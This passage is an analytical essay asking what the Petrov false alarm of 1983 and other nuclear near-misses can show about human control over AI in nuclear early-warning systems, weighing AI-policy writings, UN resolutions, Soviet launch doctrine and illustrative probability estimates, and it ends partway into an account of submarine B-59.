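# What nuclear near-misses can and cannot show about AI in nuclear warning systems

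## The argument from Petrov to human control

Stanislav Petrov (1939–2017) was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, known for judging a missile alarm to be false on 26 September 1983. In the popular version of the story, Petrov was on watch that night in a bunker outside Moscow, where computers processed signals from satellites built to detect American missile launches. The computers reported five intercontinental ballistic missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Protocol required the watch officer to pass the warning up, and the leadership would then have had minutes to decide whether to fire back. Petrov thought the United States would never start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the warning system was new and little tested, so he broke protocol and treated the alarm as false. No missiles came. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite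 warning. In this account, Petrov saved the world and received a reprimand.

Historians dispute parts of this, but it is the version that has entered the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear forces. The argument there is short: a machine raised the alarm, a man saw through it, and therefore nuclear forces need a human in the loop, meaning an arrangement in which a person must judge or approve before a system's output leads to action. That conclusion may well be right. It is less clear that the story of 1983 can support it, or that other near-misses can. (A near-miss is an event that could have led to nuclear use but did not. How close it came is a separate question, and often a hard one.)

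### How a warning system works, and why it gives false alarms

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detect missile launches and report them upward. Satellites usually give the first notice, because their infrared sensors can detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars cannot detect the missile until it climbs above their horizon, many minutes later. In the United States, an alert then goes to analysts at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, who have a few minutes to decide whether to believe it before they inform the leadership. The warning chain is the sequence of people and machines from the sensor to the leader who can order a launch, and Petrov worked near the bottom of the Soviet chain.

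A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none. Some false alarms come from the sensors, since sunlight on high cloud can look enough like a rocket plume to fool a detector. Engineers can make the detector less sensitive, but then it will miss more real launches. Other false alarms come from inside the computers. In 1979 test data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live American system, and in 1980 a faulty chip produced phantom missiles. Having two kinds of sensor helps with sensor errors, because a reflection that fools a satellite will not normally fool a radar as well, but it helps much less if the fault lies in the computer that combines their data.

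Real attacks are also so rare that almost any alarm is likely to be false, however good the equipment. Suppose a system checks the sky once a minute and wrongly reports an attack in one check out of a million, which would be an excellent error rate. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the system would give a false alarm roughly every two years, or about twenty over four decades. Over the same period it would have given no true alarms, because nobody has yet fired a nuclear missile at a nuclear-armed state.

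The possible consequences of a false alarm depend on when a state plans to launch. Under launch on warning, leaders launch on sensor data alone, before any warhead has exploded, so that they can use their missiles before the enemy destroys them. Under retaliation after ride-out (also called deep second strike), they absorb the attack and then launch whatever survives. Launch under attack lies between the two, but its meaning varies. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, uses the term when describing Soviet practice to mean a launch after the first explosions but before the attack is over. Some American authors use it to mean a launch on confirmed sensor data, which is a cautious kind of launch on warning.

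A false alarm can by itself trigger a launch on warning, but not a launch under attack in Podvig's sense or a retaliation after ride-out, because those come only after explosions and a false alarm brings none. The popular story of 1983 rests on the assumption that the Soviet leadership would have launched on warning.

### What writers on AI take from the story

*The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018), which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists first ran in November 2017, is one of the older texts that use Petrov, and the most careful. It draws from the case "a general lesson about the importance of human decision-making". Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, argues that a human who is only "notionally" in the loop is not enough, because another officer might have trusted the system and reported an attack. Kania is worried about automation bias,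 the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence or one's own judgment, and expects it to grow as people get used to relying on algorithms.

In Kania's supporting cases, humans were in the loop but failed. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, according to Kania because they would not challenge a targeting system that had labelled it a fighter. The US Navy's inquiry put more of the blame on the crew's misreading of largely correct data. In 2003 the highly automated Patriot air-defence system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents. Its operators trusted it too much and had too little preparation.

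In *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre asks what a machine would have done in Petrov's place. He answers that it would have done "whatever it was programmed to do", without understanding the consequences. That is true of every program, including one instructed to distrust any reported attack of five missiles that radar does not detect. To show that a machine would have made the wrong decision, one also has to show how Soviet engineers would have programmed it.

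*Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by the retired US Army officer Christopher Heatherly, presents a scenario in which an AI platform receives the false report that Petrov received in 1983. The platform accepts the report and relays it to the Soviet General Staff, who are too far from the daily running of the system to spot the mistake. They launch, NATO retaliates, and civilisation ends. Heatherly then proposes "Petrov's Law", under which the final decision to preserve or take life stays with humans. But the scenario already obeys this law, because the General Staff are people and they make the final decision. It lacks a human sceptic further down the chain, and a rule about final decisions does not protect that role.

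*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), published by the London think tank Chatham House, draws a milder conclusion from the Petrov story. Messmer uses it to illustrate the danger of false positives from neural networks, whose reasoning operators cannot easily inspect and which would have very little data from real nuclear crises to learn from. But Messmer also thinks AI in early warning could lower the risk of war by spotting patterns faster and so giving leaders more time. Messmer recommends that nuclear-armed states keep AI out of launch decisions and talk to each other about its other nuclear uses, but does not recommend reserving Petrov's own job for a human.

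Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* draws on the widest range of historical cases in the group. It sets Petrov beside the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a NATO exercise of November 1983 that alarmed Soviet leaders. The author argues that in each case a human's judgment was better than the doctrine of the day, while an AI trained on that doctrine might have chosen war. The author's confidence in this seems to vary. The essay first calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI would have matched Petrov's judgment, but some paragraphs later says that "a different officer, or an AI-directed control center" would likely have got it wrong. The author also grants that a very good AI might have shown restraint, perhaps more than some humans would.

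These writers disagree about what Petrov did. Heatherly says he told nobody. Messmer says he did not report an incoming attack, which leaves open what he did report. Scharre says he phoned his superiors and told them the system was malfunctioning. If Scharre is right, his superiors knew about the alarm and accepted his reading of it, and the world's survival depended on more than one man.

A bigger problem is that Kania and Brookings both contrast Petrov with another officer in his place. If that officer would probably have passed the alarm on, Petrov was unusual, and the more unusual he was, the less his example shows about the people who normally fill such posts. Kania recognizes this and calls for better training and design. Writers cannot consistently treat Petrov as both a lone exception and proof that humans are a dependable safeguard.

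### Official policy at the end of 2026

American policy favours human control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions on nuclear use. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out such decisions. This principle still allows much use of AI elsewhere in the system. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing and interpreting large streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes the remark in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), and warns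 that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of both key decisions and the plans behind them.

On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom use broader wording that covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Both texts appear in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23. The resolution goes further and demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use.

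Petrov's job was to inform the people who would decide whether to launch. If the Soviet Union had replaced him with a machine but left the launch decision to a human General Secretary, it would still have complied with the narrow US–China formula of 2024. Only the broader formulas cover the watch officer's role, so anyone who takes the lesson of 1983 seriously should find the narrow one insufficient. Brookings nonetheless uses Petrov's story to support the narrow formula.

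The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists six nuclear-armed states among the nine opponents: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. According to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, every nuclear weapon state either opposed the text or abstained, which means China abstained.

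At least three of the opponents had already endorsed human control in their own words, so this was not a vote for machine control. They seem to object to outside rules. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) reports that the US delegation feared "a global governance regime" for AI. The delegation was explaining its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general, but Klare reads the vote on the nuclear text as consistent with the same outlook.

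Non-nuclear states have continued to press for human control. In November 2026 Mexico, which introduced the nuclear text, was still promoting an international initiative to keep AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction, its foreign minister told reporters (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

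On paper, at least, very little of this policy rests on near-misses. Resolution 80/23 gives several reasons (malfunction, intrusion, hallucinated outputs, automation bias and shorter time to respond) but cites no historical episode. The words it quotes from the US–China affirmation give no reasons. Even campaigners can take their illustrations from elsewhere. In October 2025, Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, a newsletter for disarmament advocates at the UN, supported Mexico's text by pointing to a feature film, *A House of Dynamite*. Petrov figures far more in the public case for human control than in the official one, which does not depend on him.

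### The argument, premise by premise

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, though Heatherly comes close. Written out so that each step is open to challenge, it looks like this:

1. The event happened as told. The system reported an attack, Petrov judged the report false against protocol, and his judgment kept the alarm from going further.
2. Without Petrov there would probably have been nuclear war. A different officer would have passed the alarm on as real, and the people above would have believed it and launched before any warhead arrived.
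3. The case is typical of such alarms. Other false alarms, past and future, resemble this one in how they arise and in what stops them.
4. People catch false alarms reliably.
5. A machine in that place would have failed. It would have accepted the false report and passed it on or acted on it.

Conclusion: people must stay in the warning chain.

Premise 2 combines several events, each with its own probability. Suppose, for illustration, that another officer would have endorsed the alarm with probability 0.5, that the command above would then have believed it with probability 0.3, and that the leadership would then have launched on warning with probability 0.2. The chance of war without Petrov is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3%. That would be a horrifying risk for a single night, but it is far too low to justify "probably". If each probability were 0.9 instead, the chance would be 73%.

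Premises 3 and 4 draw a general rule from one night, and the literature often leaves them unexamined. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) repeats an earlier Chatham House finding that human judgment has "frequently" averted nuclear incidents. It sets aside the debate over which cases were really close calls as not pertinent to its study of complexity. That may be fair for its purposes, but the debate is one of the main things to settle for the argument from Petrov, because human judgment cannot have prevented a war that was never going to happen.

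A more modest argument is that a person can sometimes notice what the equipment misses, and that with stakes this high one should keep every check one has. Premise 1 is nearly enough to support this, and it is probably what many people who cite Petrov have in mind. The argument's weak point is the assumption that the extra check does no harm. People in the chain also make mistakes (someone let that test data into the live system in 1979), and they use up minutes that a leader might otherwise spend thinking. Whether they remove more danger than they add is a question about frequencies, and answering it requires the premises that the modest argument was meant to avoid.

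### Three kinds of claim

Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one, though they need different evidence. The weakest is that something can happen, which one well-documented case is enough to show. If the core of the 1983 story is true, a working early-warning system can report an attack that does not exist, and an officer can correctly disbelieve it. This holds even if the case was not typical, and a safety engineer would find it useful to know.

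A claim about how often something happens needs a denominator, the total number of occasions on which it could have happened. Premises 3 and 4 are claims of this kind, and single cases give them very little support. If officers catch false alarms with some fixed probability, one success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a probability as low as 5%. Heatherly counts at least nine known occasions on which the world came to the brink of nuclear war. Even if all nine were false alarms that a person caught, the catch rate could still be as low as about 72% at the same confidence level, with officers missing more than one in four. This calculation is generous because it treats the nine as a fair sample of all alarms, when they are the ones that somebody found worth retelling.

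Premise 5 is a claim of the third kind, that people do better than machines. A high success rate for people does not establish it, because the machine's rate might be higher. Comparing them requires results from both on the same or similar alarms, including alarms caused by real attacks. Every alarm so far has been false, so an officer or a program that dismissed them all without checking would have a perfect record but be useless for warning of a real attack.

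A warning system can also use both a person and a machine. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a machine lets through one false alarm in 100 and an officer lets through one in 10. If they err independently and an alarm has to get past both, only one false alarm in 1,000 gets through. Keeping the officer then cuts the rate of false alarms getting through tenfold, even though the officer alone does much worse than the machine. But if the officer has learned to trust whatever the machine reports, as Kania fears, the rate goes back to one in 100 despite the human in the loop.

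## What happened on 26 September 1983, and what is disputed

It is well established that a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches that had not taken place. The general in charge of missile warning later described the event in print, and the military appointed a commission to find out what had gone wrong. Much of the rest depends on a few people's memories, above all Petrov's. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) calls the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents "virtually nonexistent" and relies mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

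### The night at Serpukhov-15

Engineers had worked on the satellite system, called Oko (an old Russian word for "eye"), since the early 1970s, but the Soviet military formally accepted it for service only in December 1982. Ground radars could give the leadership at most about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. Satellites that detected missiles leaving their silos would extend this to perhaps 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellites sent their data to Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow, where a computer automatically classified signals as launches or not. Officers there could also view the images from the satellites' sensors.

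Petrov knew the software unusually well. He was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, spent most of his time adjusting Oko's programs, and regularly worked 12-hour shifts in the command centre to stay familiar with the system, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

Shortly after midnight the computer classified a signal as a missile launch. A siren went off and a red screen displayed the word "launch". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, a 2013 interview, Petrov recalled that he sat frozen for a few seconds and that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system then reported more launches, five in all, and the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the operators watching the satellite picture saw no missiles, and Petrov telephoned the command centre above his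 to say he judged the alarm false.

Petrov once told the Russian news agency TASS that he made the call in two minutes, while an editor's note to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a magazine reprint of the article by Forden and colleagues, gives the time as just under five. Missiles from Montana would have needed about half an hour to arrive, and he told the BBC that he felt relieved only after 23 minutes without an explosion. He had been unsure until then, saying in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, "I was only 50/50".

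Even odds don't fit well with the picture of Petrov as a man who knew the alarm was false. He guessed, but the guess was sensible even at those odds. If the attack had been real, the radars would have picked up the warheads some ten minutes after his call, and the leadership would still have had up to 15 minutes' warning. If he had endorsed a false alarm, he could not have known what his superiors would do.

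### Petrov's reasons

Podvig draws three reasons for doubting the alarm from Petrov's account. A surprise American attack seemed unlikely, even in a tense year. If one came, it would involve far more than a handful of missiles. And false alarms were a known problem with such a new system.

Petrov gave other reasons over the years. O'Reilly's *Epilogue*, the last part of a book on software, quotes him in its epigraph as saying that attacks do not start from just one base and that a computer is "by definition, brainless". He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system confirmed it, and that he doubted this was possible under the circumstances.

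Several accounts, including the one from Russia Matters, say that ground radars showed no attack. That cannot have helped Petrov much, because the radars could not have detected a missile until about 15 minutes before impact. In the first few minutes, their screens would have been empty in a real attack too. Journalists may have confused the radar crews with the people watching the satellite picture. The BBC mentions "satellite radar operators", a job that does not seem to have existed. Or the lack of radar confirmation may have become a reason for his decision only in hindsight.

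The visual check was better evidence because, although it relied on the same satellites, it did not depend on the computer's result. The fault turned out to be in how the computer handled the signal.

Petrov's famous argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles is weaker than it sounds. In *Mad Fiction*, Bruce Blair (2014), an American specialist in nuclear command and control, discusses declassified American studies of "decapitation", an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. The studies concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could do this to the United States, and Blair thinks the Soviet Union was just as vulnerable. Such an attack might involve about five missiles, although missiles that take half an hour to arrive are poorly suited to it. Petrov's inference was reasonable, but a colleague could also have reasonably rejected it.

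### What set off the alarm

The commission reportedly found that Oko's software had wrongly processed the signal in difficult lighting. Forden and colleagues worked out the probable lighting. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and it saw the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc. Soviet designers had chosen this angle because sunlight reflected from the ground then has to cross a great deal of air, which absorbs most of it.

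This precaution fails with high clouds because there is little air above them to absorb the sunlight they reflect. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one satellite. Around the equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite can line up so that clouds act like mirrors. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana pointed straight at the sun when the siren went off. They suggest that the computer registered a new launch each time another cloud caught the light. They acknowledge that the clouds are a guess, but the guess fits the Soviet Union's apparent decision in 1984 to start watching the same fields from a second angle, using a satellite in a different type of orbit over the Atlantic. At least one of the two views would then always be free of glare.

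### Where the story comes from

The first public account came from Yuri Votintsev, the colonel general who commanded the Soviet missile-defence and space-defence forces in 1983. His memoirs appeared in a Russian military history journal in 1993, though some popular accounts date his disclosure to 1998. Pozdeev (2019) confirms the 1993 date in *Zona otvetstvennosti*, a book for the centenary of Votintsev's birth. In its foreword, a later commander of the same forces calls the memoirs perhaps the first honest writing on the subject and mentions that Votintsev kept no diary. So Votintsev was probably writing about 1983 largely from memory, ten years later.

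Petrov's account reached English-speaking readers mainly through David Hoffman, who interviewed him in 1999 for the Washington Post and in 2006 for the book *The Dead Hand*. Later retellings, including *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), rely heavily on Hoffman, as does Podvig's reconstruction of events inside the bunker. The dozens of articles about that night draw on very few witnesses.

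A semi-official Russian history from 2003 describes what seems to be the same alarm but dates it to July 1983. It adds that the minister of defence had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. Podvig suspects that the July date is a mistake. The sunlight also supports September, because the alignment that Forden and colleagues describe happens near the equinox. They started from the September date, so this evidence is not fully independent, but a line drawn for the wrong night would probably not have run into the sun.

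Sources other than Petrov document the alarm, the investigation and the official finding on the cause, but almost all the evidence for his hesitation, his reasons, the odds he estimated and the reprimand comes from him. Podvig sees no reason to doubt his account, and Votintsev, who had no obvious motive to flatter a subordinate, wrote approvingly of what he did.

The most hostile treatment is *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute. It calls the night "an ordinary routine moment" and lists details that changed between Petrov's interviews. In some, he said his instructions forbade him to use what the monitor operators saw, while in others he said their failure to see a launch helped him decide. Both could be true, and he more or less says both in the BBC interview. Petrov also described a sealed red button at the command post, with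 no wires attached, but Vasily Lata, a retired general, told the institute that there had never been one. Lata was answering questions by letter 36 years later, so there is no obvious reason to trust his memory over Petrov's, and whether the button existed affects nothing else.

### What the accounts disagree about

Petrov almost certainly told his superiors about the alarm, although in some accounts he kept it to himself. Podvig, Hoffman and Petrov's own interviews all include a telephone call to headquarters. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has published both versions. In NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* he flags the alarm as false, and in NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* he decides not to tell his superiors. One BBC article says first that Petrov decided not to report the launches and later that he telephoned headquarters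 about a malfunction. The simplest reading is that he reported a false alarm rather than an attack.

It is less clear whether the alarm had already gone up the chain of command without Petrov. According to Podvig, the system automatically sent it to the command centre of the early-warning army, which ran the satellites and radars, and it "appears" to have travelled on to the central command post of the General Staff. Russia Matters also reports that the alerts went to the General Staff automatically. Forden and colleagues were more cautious in 2000. They thought this was possible, because Petrov remembered people calling him to ask for more information. But according to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the website GlobalSecurity, the satellite data reached the main warning command post, but no false warning went out to the command points that would normally have received one.

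These accounts may be compatible. A raw signal from one set of sensors could have travelled upward without the warning system as a whole issuing a formal warning. Either way, the alarm went beyond Petrov. If it went automatically to the General Staff, he could not have kept it from them by staying silent, and his contribution was to tell them it was wrong. If it went no further than the army's command centre, another group of officers stood between Petrov and the leadership, and they did not pass it on as real either.

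Whether Petrov broke protocol depends on what his job was. The BBC says he was instructed to rely on the computer's readings, and so calls his conduct "a dereliction of duty". The PIR Center article also says that he had to report the signal, not analyse it, and that officers at the next level would check it against other sensors. But Forden and colleagues say that Petrov's centre had the task of validating satellite warnings, and the BBC also reports that the decision was his as duty officer. None of these accounts quotes the instructions. Petrov may have given a human observation more weight than the rules allowed, but telling his superiors that the alarm looked false was probably part of his job.

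Little evidence supports the popular story that Petrov's superiors punished him for saving the world. He did receive a reprimand, but by his own account it was for errors in the logbook. Russia Matters reports that investigators pressed him about not having written down events as they happened. Petrov believed they wanted a scapegoat, and that rewarding him would have meant blaming the system's designers. The PIR Center asserts instead that the army discharged him for talking about the alarm without permission. The dates make this doubtful, because Petrov left the army in 1984 and the story became public only in 1993, when Votintsev told it.

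### The version in writing on AI

Of the AI writers discussed earlier, Scharre gives the account closest to the best evidence, because he includes the telephone call. Heatherly's account, in which Petrov stays silent, follows less well-supported retellings. In *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an extract from their 2021 book on AI and war, Imbrie and Buchanan describe events up to the point where the screen shows a missile strike, then write that "the technology had done its part". By then it had probably done more than display the warning, since automatic equipment was also sending the alarm to higher headquarters.

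In Heatherly's scenario, the General Staff launch after an AI platform relays the false report. If Podvig is right, a computer did relay the false report to the General Staff in 1983, and they did not launch. Petrov's call followed within minutes, so the two cases are not identical, but Heatherly still needs to explain why the generals would have believed the report.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on his website, Podvig says that keeping humans in the loop is vital but warns against overestimating their role. He thinks the design of the command system and its designers' assumptions about when an attack might come matter more than whether the technology is old-fashioned or AI. In the Soviet case, the most important assumption was about when to launch.

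### How the Soviet Union planned to launch

Podvig writes that a high-level Soviet commission considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, recommending instead that the Soviet Union retaliate only after absorbing an attack. American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so planners could count on some missiles surviving for retaliation. Geography was another reason against launch on warning. The United States had satellites and forward radars that gave its leaders at least several minutes to decide. The Soviet Union had no radars near American territory, and in Podvig's view its later satellites did not change the decision time much.

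Soviet forces began moving towards launch under attack, in Podvig's sense, in the early 1980s, and the change was still under way in September 1983. It required a large construction programme, for example so that a missile could still leave its silo after a warhead had hit the silo next door. Under both the old plan and the new one, the leadership would wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching.

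Before an alarm from Petrov's centre could lead to a launch, it would have had to pass through the command centre of the early-warning army, then the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, then the General Staff. If the General Staff considered the alarm valid, its duty officer would set up a conference call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could issue a preliminary command. This did not order a launch, but it made it technically possible to transmit a launch order and removed the peacetime block that physically prevented the launch equipment from carrying one out. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally detected explosions. The leaders would decide whether to launch only after that.

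Podvig acknowledges that the threshold for a preliminary command was "not prohibitively high". The command was also risky, because it authorised a reserve command post to order a launch on its own if its crew had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. This arrangement was meant to let the Soviet Union retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders, which explains why leaders who feared a surprise attack could still wait. Some planners wanted a fully automatic version, which Western accounts call the "Dead Hand", but Soviet documents indicate that the system never ran in that mode. A false alarm produces no explosions, so after a mistaken preliminary command the forces would have been on alert and then, presumably, stood down.

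Russia's present doctrine is less reassuring because it allows for launch on warning. Since 2020 it has listed reliable data on a ballistic-missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have not changed much and that the wording is partly meant to keep opponents guessing. If he is wrong about the procedures, the judgment of an officer in Petrov's position would matter more today than it did in 1983.

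### Blair against Podvig

Blair held that the Soviet Union adopted launch on warning, an "accident-prone" policy copied from the United States. He thought neither side could risk absorbing an attack before retaliating, because a few warheads could destroy the leadership and its communications. He said on American television that Soviet leaders, if told of an attack and given only a couple of minutes to decide, would have chosen to retaliate. He called the 1983 alarm "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war" (quoted in O'Reilly).

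Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button". In his paper, he calls a catastrophe extremely unlikely and supposes that someone would probably have recognised the alarm as false even without Petrov's report. If nobody had, at most a preliminary command could have followed.

Podvig has the better case on the formal posture. He describes the sequence of orders in detail and draws on a former Soviet officer's book about command and control, interviews with an insider and archival documents. Blair had written books on nuclear command, but his review states the launch-on-warning policy in a single sentence. Some of the disagreement may be about translation. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space Based Early Warning System*, Podvig (1994) called warning satellites vital to the *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, literally something like an "answering and meeting strike", and described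 this option as the basis of both countries' deterrence. English-speaking writers have often translated the term as launch on warning, before the first warhead lands. Podvig now translates it as launch under attack, after the first explosions. Two specialists could therefore read the same Soviet plan and disagree about when the missiles would be launched.

Podvig is also less alarmed by the episode than he once was. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol called it "all but disastrous" and described the launch arrangements of the time as unclear.

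Blair's point was about fear as well as posture, and there is evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid. In a 1981 speech, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's main objective "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983. Andropov was General Secretary by that September. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of KGB foreign counterintelligence who knew him well, described his distrust of American leaders as profound. Kalugin saw a danger that Soviet leaders would conclude that the Americans might attack and decide to strike first themselves. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning, but thinks it would have been an extremely risky choice for the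 Soviet leadership.

Still, launching on the satellite alarm alone would have meant acting very fast. According to RAND, an American research organisation, American and Russian warning systems use both satellites and radars to look for the same attack before anyone briefs the leaders. In 1983, radar could have shown the alarm to be false about 15 minutes after the supposed launches. For a launch before then, the alarm would have had to pass through three command centres, and the participants in the conference call would have had to assemble and abandon a plan built around waiting. Podvig also mentions two earlier false alarms, in 1978 and 1979, that did not set off the launch procedure, although both came before the war scare.

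His case is weakened by how thin he says the record is. He argues that there is no evidence that the higher command centres prepared to treat the alarm as real, or that the General Staff considered action, but such evidence might be missing even if they had. He has conceded elsewhere that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack, and that Petrov did not know either. That is a little hard to reconcile with "nobody would've pressed the button", unless he is unsure only how far the alarm would have travelled before someone stopped it.

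### Multiplying the safeguards

If another officer had been on duty, war would have required every step in the table below. The table gives the probability of each step, given that all the earlier ones have happened. These probabilities are invented, with one set for a reader who leans towards Blair and another for a reader who leans towards Podvig.

| Step | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
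| The other officer endorses the alarm | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The early-warning army accepts it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The Air Defence Forces accept it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The General Staff accepts it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The leaders issue a preliminary command | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| The leaders launch before any explosion | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| **All six** | **about 16%** | **about 1 in 2.5 million** |

The two answers differ by a factor of about 400,000, and neither set of values is unreasonable. Even the pessimistic answer is well below the 50% needed to call war probable. To reach 50%, the six steps would need an average probability of about 89% each.

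If the values in the table are anywhere near right, the Soviet launch posture did far more to prevent war that night than the choice of duty officer, though retellings dwell on whether another officer would have done what Petrov did. Petrov told the BBC that the others on his team were professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders, and would have raised the alarm. There is a little evidence against this. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty missile command centres, and only one obeyed. In the table, the choice of officer changes the result by less than a factor of two, while the leaders' willingness to launch before any explosion changes it by a factor of 500. With every other value left at its pessimistic level, lowering the value for the leaders' willingness to 0.001 reduces the chance of war from 16% to about 1 in 3,100.

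Treating the steps as independent can also mislead. Officers at the command centres shared the same data and, in the tense period of September 1983, the same fears, so whatever led one centre to believe the alarm would probably have led the next to believe it too. Suppose each of the three centres above Petrov accepts a false alarm with probability 0.2 in a calm period and 0.8 in a war scare, and that the two conditions are equally likely. Each centre then accepts half of all false alarms on average, and multiplying these averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, for the chance that all three accept one. The correct figure is the average of 0.2³ and 0.8³, which is 26%. Estimating each safeguard from its average performance therefore overstates the reliability of the chain.

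The table also leaves out Kalugin's route to war, in which the alarm causes no launch that night but convinces frightened leaders that an attack is coming. NATO began its Able Archer exercise some six weeks later. Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely this route to war was.

A reader who finds Podvig convincing should still give the pessimistic values some weight. Someone who is 90% confident in the optimistic values and 10% in the pessimistic ones should put the chance of war at about 1.6%, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that Podvig is wrong.

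## How close the other famous near-misses came

Writers who cite Petrov often add other episodes, as Brookings does with the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, so that 1983 looks less like a freak. How much these add depends on how close they came. Closeness here means the probability that an event would have gone on to nuclear use, in the eyes of an observer who understood how the forces worked and knew everything the participants knew, but did not know the ending. (Anyone who knows the ending can put the probability at zero, which is true but useless.)

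An event can be frightening without coming close to nuclear war. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, because a radar had reported a missile from a submarine. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). But the reported missile would have been a strange way to start a nuclear war. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the report came from one of three West Coast radars, and that the missile would land in the sea, 150 nautical miles off Oregon.

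Counting the steps that remained can also mislead. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Two fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to escort it home (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, *Too Close for Comfort*, Chatham House, 2014). Each pilot flew alone and could physically have fired without anyone's permission, so only one step remained. But six remaining steps at even odds each would together give a 1 in 64 chance of disaster. If a pilot would fire only once in 10,000 such flights, the danger with one step left is far smaller.

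### Arkhipov and submarine B-59

On the same day, near Cuba, American warships were dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. In the version most people know, the captain took this for an attack and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three officers had to agree to the launch. Two did, but Vasili Arkhipov refused.

The evidence for the setting is good. B-59 was one of four submarines the Soviet navy had sent to the area, each carrying at least one nuclear torpedo. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Americans had told Moscow about the practice charges, but nobody had told the captains. B-59's antennas were damaged, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff to ask whether war had begun.

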